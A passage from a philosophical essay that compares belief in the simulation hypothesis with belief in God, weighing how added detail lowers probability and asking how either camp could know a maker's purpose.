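Theists also complain that simulation believers fill in details without evidence. Musk assumes there are billions of simulated worlds, and Virk assumes there are players outside the game. Hanson bases his advice on a guess that simulators like parties and famous people. O'Callahan, writing for such believers, suggests as a working hypothesis that the simulators' purpose involves us, because life on Earth is the most complicated system we have observed.

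O'Callahan's guess is better than it looks if we live in an ancestor-simulation. On Bostrom's estimates, nearly all the computing in such a simulation goes into human minds, which would be odd if the simulators had no interest in people. But they might be interested only in the species or the period. In a simulation run for some other reason, we might be incidental to its purpose.

Each detail added to a claim makes it less probable, whether the claim is about simulators or God, so a fair comparison has to match claims of equal detail. Simulators may well deserve more credence than God as candidates for the intelligent being that made our world, but that claim is vague. Believers usually care about the much more specific claim that a being made our world and has a purpose for each person in it.

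Suppose a respondent holds the survey's median credences for 2024, 15 per cent for simulation and 1 per cent for God. If she thinks there is one chance in ten that simulators would have a purpose for each inhabitant, her credence that we are simulated and that each of us has such a purpose is 0.15 × 0.1, or 1.5 per cent. God would be more likely than simulators to have a purpose for each person, at least if God is perfectly good and so cares about everybody. If she is sure that God would have one, her credence in God and that purpose is 1 per cent. The simulation figure is then only one and a half times the God figure, down from fifteen times. If she thinks there is only one chance in a hundred that simulators would have a purpose for each of us, the simulation figure falls to 0.15 per cent, and a purpose given by God becomes the more probable of the two.

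Neither figure indicates what the purpose is. When someone asks a Christian how she knows what God wants, she can point to scripture, her church's teaching or her own experience of prayer. A secular reader may trust none of these, but a maker could at least send a message through them. Simulation believers have no comparable source, so when Hanson wants to know what simulators would like, he has to look at what people today enjoy watching.
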